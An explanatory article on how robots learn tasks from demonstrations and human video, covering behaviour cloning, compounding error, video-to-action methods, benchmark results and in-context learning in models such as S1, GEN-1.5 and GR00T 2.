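# Robots that learn by watching people: adapting to factory change, adapting to owners, and staying safe

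## What does it mean for a robot to learn by watching?

A robot learns by watching when it learns a task from recordings of someone doing it, instead of following a program that an engineer wrote step by step. Researchers call this imitation learning or learning from demonstration. The idea is decades old, but neural networks trained on large collections of video and robot data have recently brought it into trials on factory floors. The subject covers three abilities: learning a task from examples, coping when parts or layouts change, and fitting the robot's behaviour to the person it serves. Engineers can provide each ability by giving the neural network new input without changing the network, or by training it further.

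### Waypoint teaching and its limits

Most industrial robots do not learn by watching. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, a trained worker sets them up with a teach pendant, a portable control device. The worker drives the arm to each position, stores it as a waypoint, and adds commands such as closing the gripper. In production, the robot runs through the stored list. OSHA (1987) already described this "teach-and-repeat" technique as the usual way to set up a robot. On some machines, the worker can push the arm into place by hand. This takes less skill but still interrupts production (*Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality*, 2026).

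A robot of this kind repeats a motion precisely but senses little about what it handles. If a part is five millimetres too far to the left, the gripper still closes on the part's usual position. OSHA's manual also treats this as a safety issue. The robot's movements are predictable if the workpiece and surroundings stay constant, but a change to either can affect them. Newer collaborative robots have simpler programming screens, but *Automating Manual Tasks through Intuitive Robot Programming and Cognitive Robotics* (2026) reports that even minor product changes still require significant manual adjustment.

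A robot that replays stored positions would fail at one station on an electric-motor line in South Korea, because the positions stored for one motor will not fit the next. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the station, run by the robot maker Neuromeka, where a worker pushes three power cables through holes in a circuit board and solders them. Machines already did the coil winding, board dipping and welding on the same line, but the cable work had stayed manual. Motors arrive in random poses, the holes sit in slightly different places from one board to the next, and the cables bend as soon as something grips them. The gap between cable tip and hole is only 0.3 to 0.6 mm, and depth cameras give unreliable readings on thin or shiny parts.

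### Demonstrations with and without robot commands

The alternative is a policy, a neural network that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. The network receives new camera images throughout the task, so it can adjust the robot's movements as the cable bends. Many current policies output a short sequence of movements at once, called an action chunk. Engineers train the policy on demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done by a person or by a robot under human guidance.

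Teleoperation gives the most complete recordings. A person steers the robot directly while a computer logs each camera image with the command the robot received at that moment. *KUKAloha* (2026), a paper on steering construction robots, explains that teach pendants suit this badly because pressing buttons breaks the motion into separate steps. The amount of training data varies widely. Kim and colleagues trained their cable-insertion policy on 185 demonstrations lasting under 20 minutes in total, while general-purpose models need many thousands of hours.

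Learning from observation means learning from recordings, mainly ordinary videos of people at work, that show what happened but contain no robot commands. Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*, collected recordings with and without commands for a project of the Swiss company Mimic Robotics and the carmaker BMW. Operators teleoperated robots for 218.9 hours. Workers recorded another 76.8 hours while wearing camera gloves and a torso camera, arranged to mirror the robots' cameras. Eleven of the project's 31 tasks appear only in the worn-camera videos. Because those videos contain no commands, the team used them only in pretraining, the broad first stage of training, and taught the robots their movements from teleoperation.

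Video without commands is attractive because it is cheap. In *Introducing S1* (August 2026), the robotics company Skild AI rates teleoperation as closest to the robot's hardware but low in diversity and hard to scale. It rates video from a person's own viewpoint as far from the hardware but diverse and easy to scale. Demand for such video has reached factories. In *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, Hadid and Khandekar (2026) reported that factory workers in India had been asked to wear cameras while they do their jobs.

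Besides the missing commands, the other main difficulty is the embodiment gap, the differences in shape, reach, strength and appearance between a human body and a robot. Even with a perfect record of a worker's wrist and finger positions, an engineer would still not know how a two-finger gripper should hold the same foam gasket. *Applying Learning-from-observation to household service robots* (2023) therefore argues that a system should identify what is essential to the action and then map that onto its own hardware, rather than copy the teacher's path. A more practical answer is to narrow the gap when recording the demonstrations. For some of the recordings in Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, also from August 2026, people worked with a pair of handheld grippers, so the data contain gripper movements even though no robot was present.

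### From the Unimate to pretrained models

Waypoint teaching goes back to a patent that the American inventor George Devol filed in 1954. *Programmed article transfer* describes a machine that stores a sequence of position codes on a magnetic drum. The arm moves until the code at its current position matches the next code on the drum, then stops or goes on to the following one. An operator could erase the drum and record a new job. The machine became the Unimate, and General Motors had the first one in a plant in 1961, according to The Henry Ford's *Patent, "Programmed Article Transfer," 1961*. Generalist AI traces the wish to teach a robot from one example to this patent and to MIT's Copy Demo of 1970, in which a robot looked at a structure of blocks and built a copy. That robot saw only the finished structure, but in the 1990s Yasuo Kuniyoshi and two colleagues built a system that watched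 a person assembling blocks. *Learning by Watching* describes how the system split the assembly into operations, worked out which depended on which, and carried out the resulting plan from a different starting arrangement. It used symbolic reasoning and hand-built models of the blocks.

Neural networks came to this field through driving. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) trained a network with 29 hidden units on 1,200 simulated road images, and the network steered a converted van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that the same network could learn from a person at the wheel in under five minutes and drive at up to 20 miles per hour. The main change since then is that developers now start with a large pretrained model and adapt it, whereas Pomerleau's network started with no knowledge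 of roads. A vision-language-action model (VLA), such as Google's RT-2 or the open model OpenVLA, builds on a network trained on images and text. A world-action model builds on a video network and learns to predict how the scene will change together with the robot's movements. Chisari and colleagues call theirs a video-action model.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to train a policy on demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The engineer has N recorded pairs, each consisting of a situation sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the expert took in it. Training adjusts the network π to make the average mismatch as small as possible:

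L(π) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

The function ℓ measures how far the network's action is from the expert's. It can be the squared distance between the two movements, or 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

Squared distance is a poor training measure when good demonstrations differ. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the movement with the smallest average error goes straight into the obstacle. Pomerleau saw a related problem at road forks, where ALVINN could output two widely different directions and swing between them. Many recent policies therefore learn to generate a plausible action from random noise. In the version that Chisari and colleagues use, called flow matching, training mixes a demonstrated action chunk a with noise z in a proportion t, giving (1 − t)a + tz, and teaches the network to predict the difference z − a. At run time the policy starts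 from pure noise and removes it in steps until an action chunk remains. Depending on the initial noise, the policy can pass the obstacle on the left or the right. This is still behaviour cloning, with a better loss, because the training signal is the expert's recorded behaviour.

### Why small errors grow

The formula above averages over situations that the expert reached, but the robot must act in situations that its own earlier movements brought about. No choice of loss fixes this mismatch. Pomerleau wrote in 1988 that the network also needs examples of how to recover from a mistake. A careful driver never supplies these examples because, as Pomerleau noted in a later paper, if a person keeps the van in the middle of the road, the network is never trained on situations in which the van has drifted away from it.

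*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how much a robot's mistakes can compound. Suppose a task takes T steps, a bad step adds a penalty of at most 1, and the policy departs from the expert with probability e per step, measured in the situations the expert encountered. If each mistake affected only its own step, the total extra penalty would be about eT. But a mistake can put the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers. The measured error rate no longer applies there, and in the worst case every remaining step also goes wrong. On average, a run contains at most eT such first mistakes, and each can spoil up to T steps, so the extra penalty can reach eT².

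Suppose a policy matches the expert 99.9% of the time (e = 0.001) over runs of T = 100 steps. If its errors don't compound, it averages 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 extra bad steps per run, or one in every ten runs. If they do compound, the average can reach 0.001 × 100² = 10 per run. This happens in the extreme case where one run in ten goes wrong at the first step and never recovers, so all 100 of its steps are bad.

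*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a formula for a milder example, a sequence-prediction problem in which the learner has to build on its own earlier outputs. For the same T and e, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, which is still far above 0.1.

The bound also has a ceiling, since a run cannot lose more steps than it has. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states it as the smaller of T and eT². In robotics, the bound can reach that ceiling even on short tasks. GEN-1.5 outputs 100 movements per second, so a ten-second task has a thousand. If each were a separate decision with e = 0.001, eT² would equal T, and the theory could not rule out complete failure. Action chunks help by reducing the number of decisions, although each decision then covers more movements.

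Real robots often do much better than this, mainly because many mistakes are repairable. Ross and colleagues proved a second bound for a policy whose error rate is e in the situations the policy itself reaches. If one wrong action adds at most u to the cost of finishing the task from there with the expert in control, the total extra cost is at most ueT. With u = 1, the bound in the example returns to 0.1. This is the reasoning behind DAgger, their method of collecting the expert's corrections in situations the learner has reached. When a gripper misses a cable, u is small because it can try again, but if it snaps the cable, the motor is lost, u grows with the length of the task, and the advantage disappears. The worst cases are also somewhat contrived. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that in Ross and Bagnell's own example,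 a single demonstration is enough to learn the task perfectly.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. The policy can cause it through compounding error, or the surroundings can change, as when a part comes from a new supplier or someone moves a table. For example, Kim and colleagues' first cable policy could not guide the cable to the hole when a motor sat in a configuration missing from the initial recordings. Skild AI tested policies under increasing degrees of shift. It started with the familiar scene, moved the objects by 15 cm and then 30 cm, replaced them with different objects that had the same use, and finally rearranged them so that the robot had to do half the actions with its other arm. Policies that took their instructions in words tolerated small displacements but failed once the scene required new motions.

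### Fixed weights and changed weights

When a task or scene falls outside a policy's training, engineers have two remedies. Both concern the network's weights, the numbers that training sets.

In in-context learning, someone places an example of the task in the model's input, next to the live camera images, and the model continues from that example with its weights fixed. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small amount of task data, which changes its weights. Generalist AI tried both methods on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. In-context learning from one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds had an average success rate of 59%, compared with 83% for fine-tuning with ten rounds of weight adjustment on five minutes of demonstrations per task.

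Skild AI found a similar gap on longer tasks. Its S1 model reached 66% on unfamiliar tasks after one video, and a comparison model reached 86% after fine-tuning on 2,000 teleoperated demonstrations. Those are success rates per step, and staff intervened after failures so they could grade the later steps. If the steps failed independently and nobody helped, a ten-step task would succeed about 2% of the time at the lower rate and 22% at the higher one. Changing the weights still improves reliability, but it requires more data and a training run.

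The same choice exists when a robot adapts to its owner. The household could show the robot once where the cups go, and the robot could keep that recording in its input. Or the manufacturer could retrain the policy on a month of the household's corrections.

The two routes differ in how far earlier safety tests still apply. A test gives evidence only about the weights the robot had at the time. Because the same weights serve every task, training on a new task can change how the robot moves in situations that weren't in the new data. The size of the weight change doesn't predict its effect, since ten rounds of training taught GEN-1.5 a new task while changing its weights by less than 0.15%. After such an update, the operator has to run new tests to find out which earlier results still hold. If the weights stay fixed, the robot runs the same network that was tested, but a new demonstration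 in the input can still produce movements that no tester has seen.

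## How does video of a person become robot movement?

Behaviour cloning needs pairs of situations and actions, but a video of a person supplies only the situations. A recording of a worker pressing a plug into a socket shows the hand, the plug and the result. It doesn't show what angles a robot's joints should take, how hard the worker pushed, or the click the worker felt as the plug locked. The worker's fingers also tend to hide the plug at the moment of contact.

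Engineers fill this gap in five main ways. They can convert the video into written steps, compress it into a vector that guides the policy, map the person's hand positions onto the robot, estimate the missing actions with a second network, or train one network to predict video and actions together. Some recent systems combine several of these.

### Written steps

A vision-language model can turn a video into a list of steps, such as "pick up the bowl" and "place it on the plate". A planner then matches each step to a skill the robot already has, or a VLA takes the steps as instructions. A person can read the list and correct it before the robot moves.

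The list leaves out most of the movement, including where to grip the rim and how to tilt the bowl. The robot is also limited to the skills it already has. *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner-based system called SeeDo that can only pick things up and put them down, so it couldn't close a drawer even with a perfect description. The description may also be wrong. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026) concludes that current models identify visible objects more reliably than they interpret actions. Swapping a single verb can mislead even large models built for first-person video, and a robot that receives "take" instead of "put" will do the opposite of what the person did.

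*EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, 2026) describes movement in words. Its software compares the position of a hand or gripper at the start and end of each second and writes the difference as text, for example "move down 10 cm, tilt forward 15 degrees, open gripper". The same sentence can describe a person's movement or a robot's, so the network has the same training target for both kinds of data. For some recordings, the team added a short physical explanation of why the movement suited the situation. The network produces this text only during training. When the robot is operating, a smaller network outputs the movements directly.

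This policy averaged 80.1% task progress on five real tasks with a pair of robot arms, compared with about 35% for the best alternative way of encoding the movements. Task progress counts partly finished attempts, so the share of completed tasks may be well below 80%. The training data also included robot demonstrations.

### A learned vector

A video can guide the policy without passing through words. An encoder network compresses the recording into a vector, a list of numbers, which the policy receives along with the robot's current situation:

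a = π(s, E(v))

Here v is the video, E the encoder, s the current situation and a the action chunk. Engineers train the system on human videos and robot movements for the same tasks, adjusting the network until the vector helps predict the right movement. The vector can therefore preserve details that a written summary would omit, such as which side the hand approached from. But an engineer can't read the vector to check what the robot has taken from the video.

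After training, a new video can guide the robot through in-context learning, as with Skild AI's S1.

### Hand tracking and inverse kinematics

Hand tracking keeps much more of the original movement. Software locates the person's hand and finger joints in three dimensions, and a fixed rule converts them into a position and orientation for the gripper. *HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the gripper midway between the tips of the thumb and index finger and uses the distance between the tips to determine whether it is open or closed. It takes the gripper's orientation from the knuckles because the fingertips are too close together in a tight pinch to give a reliable direction.

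The arm's motors need joint angles. Forward kinematics is the easy calculation: for joint angles q, a function f gives the gripper's pose. Inverse kinematics searches for the angles that bring the gripper as close as possible to a desired pose x*:

q* = argmin ‖f(q) − x*‖²

A pose has six degrees of freedom, so an arm with seven joints can usually reach it in infinitely many ways. The controller needs a rule for choosing among them, such as the smallest change from the current joint angles. If a person reaches farther than the robot can, the robot cannot match the pose exactly.

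Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the converted movements, because replaying the converted path would work only if every object were in the same place as in the video. The demonstrator wears camera glasses, and software replaces their arm in each image with a virtual gripper. The system also records 29 numbers for each hand and object, most of which describe that hand or object's pose and the poses of both hands relative to it. The relative poses stay the same if the camera moves. On the robot, the policy receives the same kinds of input, except that the gripper's pose comes from the arm's joint angles.

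The robot learned each task from 30 minutes of human video, with no robot data, and succeeded in 92.5% of trials across four tasks. The tasks were putting a croissant on a plate, unstacking and restacking three cups, watering flowers with two arms, and turning a table's crank three times. The robot ran each task 40 times, with the objects starting in random positions. The same trained policy also worked on three makes of robot arm.

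A policy called ACT, trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation, reached only 51.2%. One reason is that teleoperation is slower. A teleoperated demonstration took about 60 seconds and a human one about 40, so half an hour gives roughly 30 teleoperated demonstrations or 45 human ones. The choice of policy also mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained their own policy on teleoperation for the croissant task, it reached 65%, compared with 95% from human video. But they designed the system around human video, so a different teleoperation setup might narrow the gap.

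The geometry contributed more than the edited images. On the watering task, a policy that received only raw human images succeeded 7.5% of the time. Using images from the robot itself, which removes the visual difference, raised this to 32.5%. Adding the 29-number descriptions to the raw human images raised it to 85%, and the complete system reached 95%.

The method depends on the glasses' accurate hand tracking, and success drops sharply with tracking from an ordinary single camera. It also assumes that an object stays fixed in the grip once the hand closes, so it cannot represent a part that slips or turns between the fingers. Its precision levels off at about 1 cm, more than ten times the gap in Kim and colleagues' cable task.

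### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Results like these are hard to compare because each team chooses its own robot, tasks and cameras. Gu and colleagues built a shared benchmark, RoboReel, in September 2026. Six people recorded 2,000 videos of ten tabletop tasks, half of them with unrelated objects on the table. The researchers then recreated the table and objects in a simulator, added a robot arm, and generated robot movements for training.

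The table gives success rates in percent for four of the tasks with no unrelated objects present. π0.5 is a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Method | Close drawer | Open lid | Pick up cube | Stack three cups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SeeDo: written steps and a planner | not possible | 54.1 | not possible | 0 |
| Written steps given to π0.5 | 88.3 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Evenly spaced video frames given to π0.5 | 98.3 | 93.3 | 55.0 | 11.7 |
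| Frames near key moments given to π0.5 | 100 | 73.3 | 23.3 | 8.3 |
| UniSkill: learned vector | 66.7 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Vid2Robot: learned vector | 21.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

The task affected success at least as much as the method did. The arm can close a drawer by pushing almost anywhere on its front, and the runners guide the movement. Stacking cups takes a sequence of accurate grasps and placements, and one mistake makes the attempt fail. SeeDo never succeeded at this, even though its skills received every object's exact position from the simulator.

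Giving π0.5 the video itself worked better than giving it a written summary. The summaries came from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model by current standards, so summaries from a stronger model might work better. The learned-vector results also show that the network receiving the video matters a lot. UniSkill and Vid2Robot did far worse than π0.5, which had already trained on a large amount of robot data.

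Success also fell when unrelated objects appeared only at test time. With frames from key moments, success at pressing a toaster's button dropped from 88.3% to 26.7%. Gu and colleagues also tested PointPolicy, which learns from tracked points on the hand and objects and trains on human data alone. It pushed a cube and closed a drawer reliably, with or without clutter, but did badly on three tasks that required grasping. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested point-based methods, with the gripper often arriving slightly to one side of the object.

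To check the simulator, Gu and colleagues ran two of the policies on a real robot in three tasks. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.92, but it rests on only six data points, and a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.99. The result supports using RoboReel to rank methods roughly, but not to predict how often a real robot will succeed. The benchmark also does not show whether human videos reduce the amount of robot data needed, because most of the methods trained on both.

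### Inferring the missing actions

An inverse dynamics model estimates which action a led from one situation, s, to the next, s′. This estimate is written p(a | s, s′). Faraz Torabi, Garrett Warnell and Peter Stone used such a model in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* in 2018.

Their learner first moves around on its own and records each situation, its action and the situation that followed. These records contain the correct answers, so ordinary supervised learning can fit the model by maximising

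Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, s′ᵢ)

The model then fills in the most likely action between each situation and the next in a demonstration that contains only situations. This gives behaviour cloning the pairs of situations and actions it needs. In an extended version, the learner tries the resulting policy, records what happens and repeats the process. The new records come from situations closer to those in the demonstration, where accurate estimates matter most.

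Torabi and colleagues worked in simulation, with a demonstrator and a learner that had the same body. People and robots have different bodies, so a model trained only on robot movements may produce meaningless output for a human hand. In a related method, latent action pretraining, a network develops its own codes for the changes between video frames, and a smaller set of robot data is then used to link those codes to commands. The Robot Report lists this method among NVIDIA-covered research on training robots without manual action labels.

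Even if the robot's body were identical to the person's, video would not always show how much force the person used. If someone presses on a rigid plate with a force of 5 newtons and then with 20, the images may look the same. The model can learn which force is more common, but it can't determine from the images which one the person used.

### Predicting video and actions together

A world-action model doesn't need an action label for every video, because a video without commands can still train its image predictions.

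Many of these models use flow matching for both images and actions. For example, suppose a demonstration contains a movement of a = 2 cm and training draws the random noise z = −1. Halfway between them, at t = 0.5, the network receives the mixture 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. It should output the difference, z − a = −3. At run time, the policy starts from the noise at t = 1 and subtracts the predicted difference in small steps. With four steps of 0.25, the value goes from −1 to −0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and finally 2.

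Training uses many demonstrations, and the network makes only one prediction for each mixture of noise and movement. If half the demonstrations go left and half go right, the first step from pure noise points towards their average. As the noise decreases, the current value lies closer to one group, and the later steps lead towards that group.

For an action chunk a and future images f, with separate noise zₐ and z_f, the two losses are

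L_action = average of ‖vₐ − (zₐ − a)‖²

L_video = average of ‖v_f − (z_f − f)‖²

where vₐ and v_f are the network's predictions. Training minimises their weighted sum:

L = L_action + λ·L_video

The number λ sets how much the video prediction counts in training. A teleoperated recording contributes to both terms, while a video without actions contributes only to λ·L_video. Such a video can still affect the robot's movements, because training on it changes network weights that both predictions use.

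*Ego Guidance* (2026) isolates this effect with a model that has separate branches for predicting actions and a future image, both attached to a shared vision-language model. Because it starts from a vision-language model, it is strictly a VLA with an added prediction task. Human video trains only the image branch and the shared part, and the researchers remove the image branch before the robot runs. Adding raw first-person video made the policy worse than training on robot data alone. When the researchers kept only clips with a steady camera and visible hands, about a quarter of the original hours, the video improved the results. More video also helped in simulated scenes that differed from the training scenes, but made little difference in familiar ones.

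On a real robot, however, the model completed 20 of 50 trials, compared with 22 for π0.5. It had used less robot data than π0.5 in its first stage of training, so the video may have made up for some of that difference, but the experiment doesn't show that the video produced a better robot.

Most of a video frame looks like the one before it, so a network trained to predict the next images can do well by continuing the background while learning little about the hand. To counter this, *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs videos of similar tasks from different recordings. The model receives one video with its tracked movements and has to predict the movements and images in the other. It can't copy the background, because the two scenes usually differ. After further training on robot data, success on a benchmark of learning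 from an example rose from 40.9% to 68.3% with one video model and from 59.8% to 77.7% with another. Park and colleagues multiply the action term by 48. Dividing their whole formula by 48 gives the form above with λ = 1/48, so a unit of video error counts 1/48 as much as a unit of action error.

NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* argues for starting from a video model because a vision-language model learns to describe a scene, whereas a video model learns how the scene will change when something moves. As evidence, it cites two policies with the same robot training. The one that started from a model already trained on many kinds of action data scored 36.8% on a benchmark, and the other scored 28.1%. This shows the value of the earlier action data, but it doesn't compare a video model with a vision-language model. *Ego Guidance* complicates the argument for video prediction, because predicting an abstract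 description of the future image gave 76.2% success in altered scenes, while predicting a code designed to reconstruct the image gave 60.0%. Detailed image prediction may use much of the network's capacity on details that don't matter to the task.

### GR00T 2 and the role of robot data

NVIDIA released results for a much larger world-action model, GR00T 2, in November 2026. Its training data included about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of work with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Huxiu. In a controlled comparison, training on more human video raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%.

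NVIDIA then tried 50 tasks that the target robot had not done before. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that, without demonstrations of these tasks, the robot completed 40 of them (80%) at least once. Its average success rate was only 40%, because a single success was enough for a task to count as completed. The average rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five.

The 95% figure measures learning from human video combined with robot data. Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026) describes the five demonstrations as less than three minutes of robot data, followed by half an hour of fine-tuning on one graphics card. The better test of human video is a laboratory task, lining a funnel with filter paper and wetting it. The robot succeeded 65% of the time after human demonstrations of that task, with no teleoperation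 for it, though 易 notes that it still needed general movement data for its own body.

GR00T 2 can also work with written plans. A separate reasoning model divides a longer job into steps, uses GR00T 2 to carry out each one, and checks the result. With this setup, the robot completed at least 97 of 100 attempts at each of three toy assemblies.

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2025 study from Physical Intelligence, suggests why the robot data matters. Simar Kareer and colleagues mixed human video into the training of VLAs. The video helped only when the model had already trained on a wide enough range of scenes, tasks and robots, and it then nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the human data. HumanEgo needed no robot data because its designers specified how fingers correspond to a gripper. A VLA without such a rule has to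 learn the correspondence, and it needs varied robot data to do so.

### The missing sense of touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, doubts that any amount of video will be enough to teach robots skilled handwork. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that companies are collecting the wrong data, because video doesn't record touch. The hairless skin of the human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, which people use constantly to adjust their grip. Brooks cites an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a person lights a match with and without numbed fingertips. When numbed, the person fumbles and takes several times as long, although they can see just as well.

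This goes too far as a claim about all handling of objects. HumanEgo's robot turned a crank and opened a valve in more than nine out of ten attempts after training on video without touch data, but in both cases the mechanism guides the movement once the gripper has hold of it. The filter-paper task is a stronger counterexample, because wet paper tears easily and, according to Le Fil Robotique, the robot used a five-fingered hand. However, it failed about one time in three. NVIDIA has reported that dexterity improves with more human video, based on GR00T N1.7, an earlier model trained on 20,854 hours of it. The recordings included wrist-camera footage and hand tracking, which can make up for some of what ordinary video hides but don't measure force.

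Many of the remaining failures involve the kinds of contact that Brooks has in mind. The point-based policies failed mostly when grasping, and HumanEgo can't follow an object that slips. In *Ego Guidance*, the robot unscrewed a bottle cap in one of ten trials and never hung a cup on a rack. But π0.5 succeeded only once on each of these tasks, and both policies had been trained on teleoperated demonstrations of them, so human video can't be the only cause. Poor camera views, too few examples and the length of the task could all contribute, and none of these experiments compared the same policy trained with and without touch data.

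Brooks's objection is most convincing where the right force can't be judged from an image, as with the plug that has to click into its socket. A robot can learn that part of the skill by practicing. The company MicroAGI is using reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves through trial and error, to train GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables. The training takes place in a physics simulator, which can calculate the contact between plug and socket that a video of the job leaves out.

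## How can a robot take on a new task or a changed scene without retraining?

In-context learning puts an example of the task in the policy's input, so a robot can pot a plant after watching one video and make coffee after watching another without any change to the policy's weights. The same policy can also handle some unexpected events by correcting the robot's movements as it works.

### How an example guides the policy

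A network may not learn to use a demonstration placed in its input if the scene alone predicts the movements. For example, if every training recording with a sponge and a plate shows someone washing the plate, the network can ignore the demonstration. If other recordings show people stacking the plate or wiping the table with the same sponge, the network needs the demonstration to predict what comes next.

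Skild AI trained S1 on this principle, using data that specify each task only through a demonstration, which may come from a different scene, camera position or body. To predict the robot's movements, the network has to infer the demonstrator's goal, match the objects in the two scenes and track the task's progress.

Many VLAs have learned to ignore part of their input. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted the written instruction from one model's input, and its success on a group of simulated tasks barely changed. When they asked several models for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to keep handling the original object.

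GEN-1.5 acquired in-context learning without training designed for it. Generalist AI trained the model on continuous stretches of physical work, and suggests one possible explanation is that the model learned to continue the repeated cycles in that work. A person prompts the model by dragging a recording into its 30-second input window, and live observations fill the rest.

### S1: one video, many steps

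S1's demonstrations included potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. None of these tasks appeared in its training data, and some lasted up to ten minutes. For the plant task, a person recorded a single first-person video within about six minutes, and the robot started work about five minutes later.

To measure how much the video helped, Skild AI trained two kinds of policy on between 1,000 and 100,000 hours of data. One kind received a video and the other a written instruction. Both otherwise used the same data, computing power and network design.

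With 1,000 hours of training data, policies scored 53% with written instructions and 43% with video on tasks from the training data. A video contains far more detail than a sentence, so a network with little training data can focus on irrelevant details. Video overtook written instructions as the data grew. Policies trained on 100,000 hours of data scored 66% with video and 9% with written instructions on tasks absent from training. A demonstration shows how to flip a pancake and in what order to combine familiar movements, while a short instruction may not specify either.

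These are again success rates per step, and people repaired the failures. At 66% per step, a robot working alone would complete ten independent steps in about 1.6% of attempts. To complete all ten half the time, it would need to succeed at about 93% of steps.

The average may also combine very different success rates on different tasks. Suppose the robot succeeds at 95% of the steps in half the tasks and 37% in the other half. The average is still 66%, but the robot would finish an easy ten-step task about 60% of the time and a hard one almost never. Skild AI's videos of complete runs are therefore compatible with its 66% score, but a factory can't use either to predict how often a particular job would succeed without help.

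The company also estimated how much teleoperation one video can replace. It fine-tuned the language-prompted policy on between 1 and 2,000 demonstrations of a new task, then estimated by interpolation that the policy would need about 380 to match S1's 66%. If each demonstration took five minutes, that would be almost 32 hours of teleoperation. The number of demonstrations needed depends heavily on the model and the task, however. GEN-1.5 reached 83% on much shorter tasks with about 50 demonstrations each.

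Skild AI's tests with changed scenes used five levels:

| Level | Scene |
|---|---|
| 1 | Same objects in the same places |
| 2 | Objects moved by 15 cm and turned by 30° |
| 3 | Objects moved by 30 cm and turned by 45° |
| 4 | Different objects with the same uses, at heights that differ by about 15 cm |
| 5 | Half of the actions have to use the other arm |

One test used numbered levels to measure how far the scene departed from the training data. At level 5, the language-prompted policy lost up to three times as much performance as the video-prompted one. A person can record a new video in the rearranged scene to give the policy a plan that fits the new layout.

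In another test, the training conditions stayed the same but the scene differed from the one in the video. Performance suffered little when objects were moved or replaced, and dropped substantially only at level 5. An operator could therefore reuse a video after small changes to a workstation, but would need a new one if the robot had to do the job differently.

### Why the headline scores aren't comparable

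With one example in its input, GEN-1.5 scored 59% on complete short tasks rather than single steps. Fine-tuning it with one round of weight adjustment on one minute of data gave 66.5% on a task outside its training. In some cases, however, putting the example in the input worked better than one to five rounds of training on the same data.

Generalist AI also gave a robot separate recordings of someone unzipping a pencil pouch and taking money out of it. The robot did both in sequence and added the movements in between. But the company describes skills learned in context as more brittle than fine-tuned ones.

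In *RoboTTT*, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) tested one-video learning on a circuit-building task with 80 possible configurations. They trained the robot's policy on 20 of them, using robot recordings and videos of people, then showed it a video of a person building one of the other 60. The written instruction was always "assemble circuit", so only the video identified the right configuration. The robot succeeded in six of ten trials, while a policy with a simpler form of memory never succeeded. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the robot's success rate is wide, from about 26% to 88%.

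| | S1 | GEN-1.5 | RoboTTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Video | Camera images and movements, 3 to 12 seconds | Video of a person |
| Test | Multi-step tasks absent from training | Short tasks not deliberately included in training | New configurations of a trained task |
| What counts as success | One step, with people repairing failures | The whole short task | The whole assembly |
| Result | 66% | 59% | 6 of 10 |

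These results don't show which model is best, because the tests differed. GEN-1.5 had to complete whole tasks, but they were short, and its examples included the gripper's movements. S1 had to infer the movements from video and handle longer tasks, but people fixed its failures. RoboTTT worked without help, but on a kind of assembly it had already been trained on. A fair comparison would need the same robot, tasks and scoring.

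### Learning from what has just happened

Most policies act on only the current camera images or the last few. This can cause errors when two stages of an assembly look alike, because the policy has no record of which stage the robot has completed. RoboTTT keeps a record that covers more than four minutes.

It does this with "fast weights", which belong to small networks inside the policy and change while the robot works. At each moment, the policy converts its current information into a key k and a value v. A small network f then takes one training step towards producing v when it receives k:

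W_new = W_old − η∇‖f_W(k) − v‖²

Here W stands for the fast weights and η sets the step size. In the simplest case, f multiplies its input by a single number W. If k = 1, v = 2, η = 0.25 and W starts at 0, the first update changes W to 1 and the second changes it to 1.5, so the network's output gets closer to 2 each time.

RoboTTT changes only the policy's fast weights during a run, and it resets them to the same starting values at the beginning of each run. For testing, the fast weights are therefore more like the contents of a prompt than a retrained network, because nothing carries over to the next job.

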